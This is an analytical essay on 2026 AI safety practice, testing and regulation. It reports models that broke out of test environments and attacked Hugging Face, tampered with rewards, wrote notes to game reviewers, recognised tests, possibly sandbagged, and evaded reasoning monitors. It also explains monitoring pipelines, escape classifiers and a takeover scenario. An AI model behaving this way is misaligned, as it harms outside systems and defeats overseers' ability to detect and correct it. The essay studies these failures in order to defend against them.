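The alert and the check take about half an hour each. That hour would have been soon enough to prevent most of the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents took less than 13 hours to get from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. OpenAI estimates that the system would have raised the alarm even earlier, more than a day before the breach, but it tested this on old records, using monitors it had improved with hindsight.

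An hour may be too long for a faster model. By November OpenAI had added a system called Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. The output also stops if Control Room itself fails. If a research model reaches the internet, the work now pauses automatically. In other cases, most of the remaining delay comes from people deciding what to do.

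Monitoring uses roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers. Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights. The 20% applies only to monitored inference, so Constantin overstates it by calling it a fifth of the machine. If monitored inference made up half of a company's computing, the overhead would be 10% of the total.

The stages are what keep the cost down. With invented figures, suppose the small detectors add 10% to the cost of a session, a full investigation costs five times as much as the session, and the detectors pass on 2% of sessions:

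overhead = 10% + (2% × 500%) = 20%

If the developer made the detectors sensitive enough to pass on 10% of sessions, the overhead would rise to 60%. Staff time also limits sensitivity. A company that ran 20,000 sessions a day, with one false alarm per thousand, would interrupt its staff with 20 false alarms a day, and people who get that many start to ignore them.

The system also depends partly on the model's written reasoning, and according to its card, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading that kind of monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz expects such monitoring to lose most of its value in the cases that matter most, but he accepts that, for now, monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they see both the reasoning and the actions. OpenAI's detectors of internal activity provide further evidence, and network barriers work regardless of what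 the model writes. In October 2026, METR reported that a review of OpenAI's internal monitoring had found gaps in it.

### Anthropic's pauses

In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (19 August 2026), Anthropic says its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its own higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. It had also stopped hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly inside the company and for longer at outside organisations, so the two companies' responses were more alike than the headline suggested.

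Before it resumed the tests, Anthropic built a classifier that checks whether a model is trying to break out of its environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's August system mostly relied on people to stop the work after an alert. Automatic blocking is faster, but it works better for behaviour that a classifier can recognise from a single step than for behaviour that only looks bad over a whole session.

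Anthropic changed the classifier before using it in training to avoid creating an incentive for the model to evade it. Most of the RL had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still on hold pending human review or a better classifier.

Some of Anthropic's most useful interventions came well before the summer's incidents. In February, while training Mythos Preview, it noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The model was also adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier, changed the environments and resumed training, which was a small loss in a run that takes months.

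By spring the company was producing reinforcement learning (RL) environments faster than it could check them. It had also found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April it stopped all changes to its RL environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. It found faults in more than 10% of the environments it was using, including broken tasks and tasks that rewarded cheating, and returned those environments to use only after repairing them.

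To find out how much such faults matter, Anthropic trained a model of its large Opus class on 80 real environments where models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations that drew on the summer's incidents, the resulting model tried to break out and attack other systems. It also tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. The experiment shows that checking the tasks is safety work that a developer has to do before the training run. It doesn't show what a few bad environments would do in an ordinary run, because it deliberately concentrated them.

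Anthropic also found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about a training environment as false alarms, so the environment stayed in use for longer than it should have. The company is tightening the rules for dismissing warnings.

Holding back models also took people away from other work. From April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off pretraining and RL, and paused most new product features until each team had met set conditions. OpenAI also mentions great cost and delays to its research. These burdens are the main reason to doubt that a company would keep holding back if its competitors did not. Anthropic says it wants a coordinated and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down.

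### Tests that are too weak

All of these decisions rest on test results. A developer that wants to proceed has a reason not to push its model too hard in testing, because a high score in a hacking test brings expensive safeguards. METR lists full elicitation, which means trying to bring out everything a model can do, among the promises that company policies share, but an outsider who sees only a final score can't tell whether the testers did this.

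Testers can miss a dangerous ability if they make too few attempts. If a model succeeds at an attack in 5% of attempts, it has a 60% chance (0.95^10) of failing ten times in a row. A tester who stopped after ten failures would probably report that the model lacked the ability. A criminal who made 100 attempts would have a 99.4% chance of at least one success.

The standard OpenAI used in August gives some protection against this, because a developer that has to rule out an ability can't treat ten failures as proof that the model lacks it. It has to run more attempts, give the model better tools, or accept that the question is open and add the safeguards. A developer that adds safeguards only after showing that the ability exists benefits from every weakness in its tests.

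### Safeguards on, safeguards off

To interpret a test result, readers also need to know which safeguards were running. OpenAI's published hacking scores for Astra are for the version offered to vetted security users, not the one ordinary customers get. That version is the right one for estimating what a thief or an insider could do with the model, but its scores overstate what an ordinary ChatGPT user could do.

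Other figures measure only one of several safeguards. On OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's refusal rate understates the protection in the product, because customers' requests also have to pass separate classifiers. It overstates the protection in a helpful-only version inside the company, because that version isn't trained to refuse.

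OpenAI also says that the safeguards on its products in July would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. This may well be true, but the agents in that attack ran without them. A developer's own testers and researchers often use a model without the safeguards that customers get. For a model that will be used both ways, the developer should publish results with safeguards on and off, because each set shows how the model behaves for only one of these groups.

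Astra's most striking result came from a test that OpenAI built after the attack. The test combined the hardest tasks from the same hacking test with a tempting opportunity to break into the surrounding systems. Without the safeguards on OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol took this opportunity in 56% of tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement two days later, gives Sol's rate as 48% in what appears to be the same test. The difference hardly affects the comparison, but such percentages depend on the details of the set-up.

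If a model misbehaves in none of n tests, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level.

| Tests without a failure | Highest rate that still fits | Failures that rate would give in 20,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 600 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 60 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 6 |

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July test, so a hundred clean results would have provided little reassurance. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it would elsewhere.

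### Models that recognise a test

That assumption is getting weaker. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6 Astra was already very good at recognising them, sometimes without writing anything down. He thinks people should assume future versions will always know when they are being tested, unless OpenAI changes course.

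The effect on a test can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate r in real work, recognises a share a of its tests, and behaves perfectly in those. The tester will then observe:

observed rate = (1 − a) × r

If the model recognises 90% of the tests, the observed rate of misbehaviour is a tenth of the true rate. If it recognises all of them, the tester sees no misbehaviour, however many tests there are. More tests of the same kind would reduce the statistical error in the table above, but not the error caused by the model recognising tests.

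A model may notice that a task looks artificial and still behave exactly as it otherwise would. It may even behave worse, as Mythos 5 did when it decided that its surroundings were simulated and carried on with a real attack. But Astra's perfect score on the baited tasks could mean either that it respects limits or that it spotted the bait. OpenAI found the same pattern in an office setting, where Astra never tried to get around a refusal by a second model that reviews its actions. This second result adds some evidence that Astra respects limits, but Astra may have recognised that test too.

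A model might also do badly on ability tests on purpose. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than its predecessor on some of the biology tests, and Mowshowitz worries that it was holding back. Nothing published about those scores rules out a more ordinary explanation, such as training that focused on other subjects. A developer can check whether a model is holding back by training a copy to do its best on the task and seeing whether the score rises sharply.

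The most promising remedy is to base tests on real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes predicting misbehaviour by simulating employees' sessions with Codex, the company's coding agent. These simulations should be harder for a model to distinguish from real use. Alerts from actual internal use are better still, so OpenAI's new rule that staff examine them before public release is a good one. But relying on these alerts means testing the model on employees' real work, when it can already do damage, so the developer needs monitoring and limits on access in place before internal use begins.

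### What outside evaluators can see

Outsiders could correct for some of a company's bias, but only on the company's terms. After the August finding, OpenAI said it would let government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra and give them recommended security controls for the riskier work. The system card for GPT-6 Astra includes alignment tests by AISI and Apollo Research. The card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports misaligned behaviour that AISI found, so at least some unwelcome results reach the public.

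Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The test environment has no internet access by default, and the tester must verify this before each evaluation. The tester must let the model try to break out of the environment under close supervision, to find weaknesses in advance, and must confirm that each task can be solved. A monitor must watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and end the test if the model goes beyond its task.

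One of the rules corrects a mistake from the summer. Testers should now tell a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves a connection open, the new instruction still applies, but the old statement would be false and could lead a model to conclude that the real companies it can see are part of a simulation.

These are reasonable conditions for anyone who handles a model without its safeguards, and Anthropic says it follows them too. However, they make outside testing slower and more expensive, which favours large institutes over small groups. If a test needs internet access to be realistic, Anthropic and the evaluator decide together whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that oversteps its limits.

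Limits on what an evaluator may learn or publish are separate from security conditions. An evaluator who gets only the finished product, with its safeguards on, can't measure what the model is able to do. One who can't read the model's reasoning will struggle to tell whether it behaved well only because it recognised the test. Time also limits what an evaluator can learn, and METR had three weeks with GPT-5. The developer may also have the right to remove material before publication. OpenAI had this right over the report by Wijk and colleagues, and Anthropic used it on METR's October assessment of Anthropic's research.

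Some secrecy is fair, since a full account of a model's hacking skills or a company's defences would help attackers. A developer could still let the evaluator state publicly what kind of material the developer had removed and whether it would change the conclusion. Even an evaluator with excellent access can only advise. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leaders may release a model over the objections of their own safety group, and an outside evaluator has less standing than that group.

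## Is it better to learn from public use?

An outside evaluator may have three weeks with a model, while the public can use it for as long as it is on sale and asks for things no tester would think of. Some people therefore believe that developers learn more about safety by releasing models than by holding them back, and a few believe that long delays before release make the world less safe. Most of these views are objections to keeping a finished model from the public, although people often present them as objections to early safety work.

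### Failures that only users find

OpenAI calls learning from public use "iterative deployment". The developer releases a model, watches how people use it, fixes what goes wrong and applies the lessons to the next, more capable model. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI says it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any mental task a person can, to arrive in one jump. A developer who expects a jump has to treat each model more cautiously than its abilities seem to warrant, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it released GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages. The company now expects AGI to be one point in a long series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

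Public use reveals rare faults because there is so much of it. Suppose a fault occurs in one conversation in a million. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing it, but a service with 100 million conversations a day will produce it about 100 times daily. In *Why we should regulate AI before deployment*, the Centre for Future Generations gives the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which made threats and tried to seduce or manipulate users. It adds that people got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its launch, despite thorough testing.

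A hundred bad conversations among 100 million are still hard to find. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI searches for them:

1. An AI model acting as a judge reads past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allow it, and picks out those in which the user becomes more upset or frustrated.
2. The judge works out whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change, and quotes the evidence.
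3. The judges group the faults they have found, to show patterns across millions of conversations.

Nobody tells the judges which faults to look for. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one, a user who had felt a strong earthquake asked where its centre was. ChatGPT described a different earthquake and kept insisting that there was no evidence of a recent one in the user's area. In another, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. A third user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro, ran the one ChatGPT wrote and lost all their data. That mistake would have been difficult to detect before the user complained.

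As a check, Sheahan had the judges compare three generations of ChatGPT models from conversation text alone. They found differences users had already noticed, such as GPT-5's less chatty tone. More capable judges also rated the severity of faults more like human experts did, so the method should improve as models do.

The study is good evidence that a company can find unexpected faults in real use, but weaker evidence that only public use could have revealed them, because Sheahan doesn't report how many of the faults OpenAI's earlier tests had missed. A worsening mood is also a poor way to detect some of the worst misuse, since a user who gets help with a fraud is likely to be pleased. The judges did catch ChatGPT polishing a message that asked someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams, but only because they took the pleas for money as signs of the user's own distress. Sheahan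 calls the catch fortunate. The method also can't detect faults while an agent works alone overnight, because there is no user whose mood could change.

Learning from failures works well when the first failure does little harm. If a model loses a spreadsheet, the harm is limited to one person, and OpenAI can correct the model afterwards. Waiting for a failure is too dangerous when a model could help someone spread a disease. A developer also can't take back published weights after discovering a problem.

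Developers can also learn from use that isn't public. OpenAI credits iterative deployment with revealing the failures its tests had missed in its long-running model, although only a limited group of staff had used it. In this sense, iterative deployment means letting more people use a model in stages and monitoring it from the first stage, which is a form of early safety work.

Critics worry about who bears the burden of proof before a model moves to the next stage. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argues that the company's 2025 statement subtly tips it towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). He also says that the slow release of GPT-2 was fully consistent with iterative deployment, so OpenAI had no need to describe that caution as part of an older way of thinking. In August 2026, OpenAI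 did the opposite of what Brundage feared when it applied its strictest rules to Astra because it could not rule out a danger. But OpenAI had written those rules itself and could change them.

### Harm that depends on who is using the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued since 2024 that developers are wrong to look for safety in the model itself. Their essay for the newsletter AI Snake Oil, *AI safety is not a model property*, uses the example of phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link to a malicious page. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. The harmful part is the page, which is not included in the model's input. To be sure its model never wrote a phishing email, a developer would have to stop it from writing any emails.

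They find the same problem elsewhere. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask are about ordinary biology, and the hardest steps, such as getting materials and working with them in a laboratory, take place away from the computer. A propagandist can ask a model for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading context later. Giving the model more information about its users would make it easier to judge their intentions, but an attacker could steal that private data.

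*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that safety engineers already assess self-driving cars for particular roads, speed limits and weather. The paper calls this downstream safety and contrasts it with the upstream safety of frontier AI, which concerns what a model can do before anyone has chosen a use for it. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) objects on political grounds that when experts treat risk as an objective property of models, they hide the human choices about which harms to measure and put technical fixes ahead of questions about people's rights.

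Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong in the systems an attack has to pass through. Email scanners and lists of dangerous sites stop phishing whether a person or an AI wrote the message, and companies that make DNA to order can screen what customers ask for. They argue that testers should try to learn what attackers will soon be able to do, so that defenders can prepare, rather than ask whether a model could be misused, since any model could be.

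Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), extends this to policy. They think regulators are right to focus on the use of AI more than its development, with exceptions such as transparency, because a technology's risks are hard to work out before people use it. They favour resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb a shock and recover. They oppose nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit how many people can get powerful AI, which they think includes removing dangerous knowledge from models. They think such measures draw attention away from sturdier defences and leave everyone exposed if the one barrier fails.

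*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) also questions whether restrictions last, estimating that the best models are at most a few months ahead of widely available ones. It accepts that testing models before release could still help by giving defenders time. As a precedent, it cites software that finds security flaws automatically. This software has been far better at the task than unaided people for years, and anyone can download it for free. Defenders gained more from it than attackers, partly because they have deeper access to their own systems.

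This argument is largely convincing about misuse, but it does not cover everything developers worry about. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply, argues that some measures make sense inside the model and others in the system around it, so a blanket rule for either is unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had themselves written that their case applied less strongly to accidents and reward hacking. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were reward hacking and had no malicious user.

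MacCarthy and Beier (2026) argue in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the summer's attacks resulted from badly designed development and testing, not from customers' use of a product, and that the law should therefore cover development too. They cite a report that companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their experiments went wrong. Their statement that the models had not been released is too sweeping, since GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but the attack on Hugging Face still came from a test.

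The principle that safety depends on context supports protection before release as much as after it, because a test network inside an AI company is also a context. In July, one such network was a more dangerous context than ChatGPT. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, which supports having strong defences outside AI companies, but those defences did not keep the agents out.

### How Narayanan and Kapoor changed their position

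In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discussed. They expected a company to try an AI system on minor tasks long before giving it access to anything important. In their example, if a robot sent to buy paperclips stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. OpenAI's hacking test was supposed to be that kind of low-stakes trial, but agents did damage during the test.

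In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept part of the criticism. They write that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want more investment in control, meaning methods such as isolation and monitoring that limit a model's actions even if it is misaligned. They still expect an extra dollar spent on control to do more good than one spent on alignment.

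They also think the summer's events support their belief that AI dangers grow gradually. The public learned about the rogue agents while the agents were still bad at hiding their actions and far from causing serious harm, and the reaction was fierce. This is a fair reading of the damage so far, but the margin of safety is less reassuring because in several of the British cases it depended on people being alert.

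In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called for a broad range of defences, with resilience at the centre and alignment as one part. In a September note, Narayanan also argued that the usual approach could fail if AI builds its own successors in a fully closed loop. Without enough moments to step in, people could lose control, and Narayanan thought regulators would do better to target such a loop than the amount of computing power in a training run. Such a rule would govern how companies develop AI. By late 2026, two of the best-known advocates of regulating use also wanted protection inside the laboratory.

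### The gap between secret and public models

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, argues against delayed release for almost the opposite reason. It thinks the greatest danger comes from models inside companies, and that holding them back from the public makes this danger worse. *Beware delaying public deployment* sets out a simplified path to an AI takeover:

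1. A company starts to use a model that can do AI research by itself. The public has no access to it.
2. The model helps to build a more capable successor.
3. The company releases the successor. If the successor is both able and inclined to take over, it does. If not, the company uses it for research and the cycle begins again.

The project argues that a check at release would come too late to prevent the catastrophe, even though the catastrophe happens in step 3, because the model that did the research had already settled its successor's goals. In *AI 2027*, a model called Agent-4 automates research in late 2027 and builds the misaligned Agent-5. By December, the leaders of the company and the government defer to Agent-5. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030, years after people lost the chance to stop it. The same reasoning applies if the models serve a small group of people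 instead of a goal of their own.

The project thinks a company would probably fail to keep a dangerous successor locked up until it was safe. A model that capable could pretend to be safe, win the political argument over its own release, escape, or be stolen. The company would also face competitive pressure to release it, because it would be extremely useful.

Delaying public release also has drawbacks. The public and most officials form their idea of AI from the models they can use, so they will be less prepared if the most advanced models are far ahead of those. Fewer people can use the strongest abilities, which concentrates power. Outside researchers can't study the best models or use them for safety work. The project thinks that giving access to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, misses most of the benefits of public release.

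When progress is faster, the same delay in release leaves a larger gap between a company's internal models and those the public can use. Mythos-level ability stayed out of general use for fifteen weeks. In that time, the length of the tasks that models can complete would have grown about 1.4-fold at the pace that held until 2025, but about 1.9-fold at the recent pace. This calculation assumes that the company's internal models improve at the same rate as public ones, so it would understate the gap if secret models were speeding up the company's research.

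The project makes large concessions about misuse. It thinks that holding back the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse probably reduces danger in the short term. Over roughly one to five years, it finds the effect unclear, because public use teaches people about the risks and gives more defenders access. In the longer term, it expects delay to be harmful but isn't certain. It also treats dangers separately, since defence is probably harder in biology than in hacking, but a company can refuse dangerous biology requests with less harm to defenders.

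The project also names what may be the biggest drawback of early release. Competitors can use a public model for their own AI research or train on its answers, so release may speed up the whole field and shrink the leader's advantage. The project guesses that the benefits are larger, but is far from confident. It accepts that delaying release might be a useful first step towards slower development, and asks people who support delays for that reason to admit it, at least to themselves.

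Its most unusual proposal is that a company with a model nearly or fully able to automate AI research should release the model to the public before using it for that research, which reverses the normal order. The company could then first observe the model where less is at stake than in the design of its successor. OpenAI's results offer some support, since its models attacked other systems far less often when they ran as they do in its public products.

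The proposal would still require tests, classifiers and secure weights before customers could use the model, so safety work would start earlier. One weakness is that a period of internal use may help a company judge a model's alignment. The project admits this, though it would prefer that the model be used for work less sensitive than AI research. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because research use begins gradually, such as when an engineer asks the new model to fix some code, and outsiders could not easily tell when it had begun.

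The project's essay, published about four months after Mythos Preview went into internal use, doubts that making companies pay for substantial harm would affect internal deployment, because it assumes that internal deployment does no direct harm. Within weeks, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which undercuts that assumption. The attack strengthens the project's case that internal models need attention, but weakens its objection to liability, which nobody in the Narayanan and Kapoor camp shares.

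In *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, the Stimson Center warns that restricting models like Mythos could give more power to a few companies and governments while drawing money away from repairing vulnerable systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, considering only the interests of people who already exist. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, though a badly run pause could do more harm than good. This plan is close to what the AI Futures Project fears, unless the company also stops using the model to build the next one during the pause.

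Recent reporting suggests that this problem already exists. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to report that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubt these models can ever be released safely. Some staff want to keep future models for internal use. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, which is the AI Futures Project's central point. But the employees' fears also count against the project's remedy, because releasing such a model would close the gap between internal and public models by exposing everyone to one that may be unsafe.

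### Who pays for early safeguards?

Early safeguards require money and, more importantly, time. At OpenAI, monitoring alone uses about a fifth as much computing as the work it monitors. A company that accepts the expense and delay may lose customers to one that does not. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* (2026), the law firm CMS expects shareholder pressure and fierce competition to make it difficult for companies to hold a model back.

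This pressure has affected safety decisions. Two OpenAI employees told executives that nobody was properly monitoring new models during testing, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no protections. They spoke anonymously, but the newspaper had seen the messages.

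A company can have a financial reason to skip a safeguard that would save society more than it costs. Suppose a $20 million safeguard prevents a 5% chance of $1 billion in damage, which saves $50 million on average. If the company would bear only a tenth of the damage, the safeguard saves it just $5 million on average, so buying it loses money. The company would have to bear more than 40% of the damage to come out ahead. In the attack on Hugging Face, much of the cost likewise fell on a company that had no say in the test.

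Skipping safeguards can also waste time. If monitoring and checks make a 20-week training run 10% slower, they add two weeks, which is as long as OpenAI's halt to reinforcement learning after the attack. Preventing one such halt would therefore have made up for the added time.

The argument from competition is much weaker against modest safeguards than against long pauses. A two-week disadvantage is small compared with the few months that separate the best models from those anyone can download, so it is a poor reason to leave a hacking test unmonitored. But a company that stopped development alone for half a year could lose its lead, and the models that overtook it might come from a less careful developer. This is a serious reason to want common rules for any long slowdown.

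### Four policies compared

The table compares four policies a developer could follow, assuming it does nothing else. The first tests a model and adds safeguards just before release. The second withholds a finished model from the public while training and internal use continue. The third requires tests, security and monitoring before employees use the model for real work. The fourth delays release and also slows training and internal adoption.

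| Policy | Misuse by the public | Theft of weights | Misaligned internal agents | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check at release only | Reduces it, if the safeguards hold | No protection before release | No protection before release | Little effect if the check is short |
| Delay release only | Reduces it for some months | No protection, and a more valuable secret to steal | No protection, and more time at work unseen | Makes it worse |
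| Check before internal use | Helps, because the results are ready before release | Protects from then on, but not during training | Catches some problems and limits the damage from others | Little effect unless outsiders see the results |
| Slow development as well | Gives defenders more time | Gives time to improve security, but existing weights still need it | Gives time to find faults before the next model | Smaller gap, unless rivals keep going |

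Delaying release does well in only one column of the table, and only temporarily, but that benefit can be enough to justify a delay. The delay to Mythos Preview gave the makers of major operating systems and browsers time to repair flaws before criminals could use a similar model. However, delaying public release doesn't protect anyone from the model while employees are using it.

Checks before internal use need not delay public release. Much of the work is the same testing done sooner, and finding problems early leaves fewer to discover in the final weeks. Mythos Preview had a 24-hour review before internal use. A ten-day review would still have been much shorter than the public's wait, and it might have found some of the behaviours that the 24-hour review missed.

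The argument about cost and competition is the most direct objection to early safety work, and it is strongest when a single company bears the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against nonproliferation also applies to training, because it is a reason not to filter dangerous knowledge out of the data. It is not an argument against securing the weights or monitoring the agents, and they now call for more controls of that kind. The AI Futures Project objects to delay at the point of release because it wants people to intervene sooner.

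These positions conflict when a model fails its check before internal use and the developer can't repair it. Releasing the model would be reckless, and the AI Futures Project most fears developers using such models in secret. The developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint or stop, and either choice slows development.

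## What does the law require before a model is released?

The law leaves a developer almost entirely free to decide what to do with a model that fails a check before internal use. The European Union, California and New York have rules that apply to a model before the public can use it, but these mostly require a company to assess its risks and report them to officials. None requires a company to get permission before its employees use a model. Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI safety.

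The rules in different places have much in common. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks, which most leading companies already do voluntarily.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest rules for these models cover those with "systemic risk", which normally means any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold, and it can learn this before training ends. It must also assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

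A Code of Practice fills in the details, and companies can sign it to show that they comply. Signatories promise to assess risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including during development. They give the Commission's AI Office a framework describing their procedures and, when they place a model on the market, a detailed report on that model. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, this report must describe how the model has been used, including in developing and evaluating other models. The AI Office supervises compliance, and the Commission has been able to fine companies since August 2026.

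The Act may cover a model that only employees use. Its rules for general-purpose models apply when a company places a model on the market. But as Kwon and Casper explain, the Act also covers an AI system that a company puts into service in the EU "for own use". A recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. An internal model with tools and access to company computers would usually fit this description. The same recital exempts some purely internal uses, but says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

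The Act does not apply to research, testing and development that come before such use. It also exempts systems that a company builds and uses only for scientific research. Kwon and Casper don't think this second exemption covers a model that speeds up commercial AI development. Their reading is plausible, but they describe key boundaries as untested. A recital can also guide how a court interprets the Act, but it does not itself create a duty.

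### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Both laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a new model until outsiders get access. Other duties begin earlier. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must review those assessments when it decides whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of internal use,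 but California lets a developer propose another reasonable schedule.

The two laws differ mainly in how officials find out about developers and accidents.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | None | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, renewed every two years |
| Who receives the summaries | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
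| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Employees who raise concerns | Legal protection and an anonymous channel, with monthly updates | No equivalent provision |

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an event generally counts as an incident under the state laws only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, though the laws also cover a model that uses deception to evade its developer's controls. It is therefore unclear whether a developer would have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which agents stole data and credentials but injured nobody.

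Neither state has an independent way to verify what a company reports. In Massachusetts, the Senate passed a provision in July that would require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). The House version of the bill does not include it, and the two chambers have until 5 January to agree.

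### Three gaps in the rules

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared the EU, California and New York rules and a 2025 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found that all four borrow product law's assumptions that a company develops a product before selling it and that the danger comes from the sale. These assumptions leave three gaps in the oversight of internal use.

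The state laws do not define "extensively", so their coverage is unclear. Suppose ten researchers let a model work day and night on the code that will train its successor, while 5,000 other employees use a second model to draft emails. A rule that counted users would cover the email model but not the research model. The 2025 federal bill would make developers hand over code, training data and weights on request, but its ban on deploying a model without complying applies only once the model leaves the developer's custody.

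**A one-off assessment can miss later changes to a model.** Each new version of a public product is a natural time to test, whereas staff can retrain an internal model every week, connect it to new tools or split it into several variants. The EU Code handles this best because it ties new assessments to changes such as more computing power or additional tools. But the company decides whether a change is "material", and small changes can add up. If a model became 5% more capable each week, and its developer counted only changes above 10% as material, the model would be 89% more capable after 13 weeks (1.05^13 = 1.89) without any week's change requiring a new assessment.

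Customers, journalists and competitors notice problems with a public model, but nobody outside the company sees an internal one. A regulator with the power to demand documents has to know which company to ask and what to ask for, but it may need those documents to find out. Kwon and Casper point out that under the 2025 federal bill, a company could run a powerful internal system for years, in breach of its duty to cooperate, and nobody would find out unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

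Finding the companies is probably easier than is often claimed. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States' emerging system of oversight, and officials know who they are. Finding the models is much harder, and New York's register will list developers but not the models each one is running.

### Six months inside a company

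Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, enough to fall under all three sets of rules. The company earns more than $500 million a year and has signed the EU Code. From January to June 2027, staff in San Francisco, New York and Dublin use the model for AI research. The company then retires it without ever giving outsiders access.

| Stage | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
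| During training | Notify the Commission once the company knows the model will cross the line | Have a published framework | Have a published framework and be on the state's register |
| When staff start to use it | Assess and reduce systemic risk | Review the risk assessment, if the use is "extensive" | The same |
| During the six months | Assess again after changes the company considers material | Two confidential summaries | Two confidential summaries |
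| After a serious accident | Report it to the AI Office | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| At the end | Nothing further | Nothing further | Nothing further |

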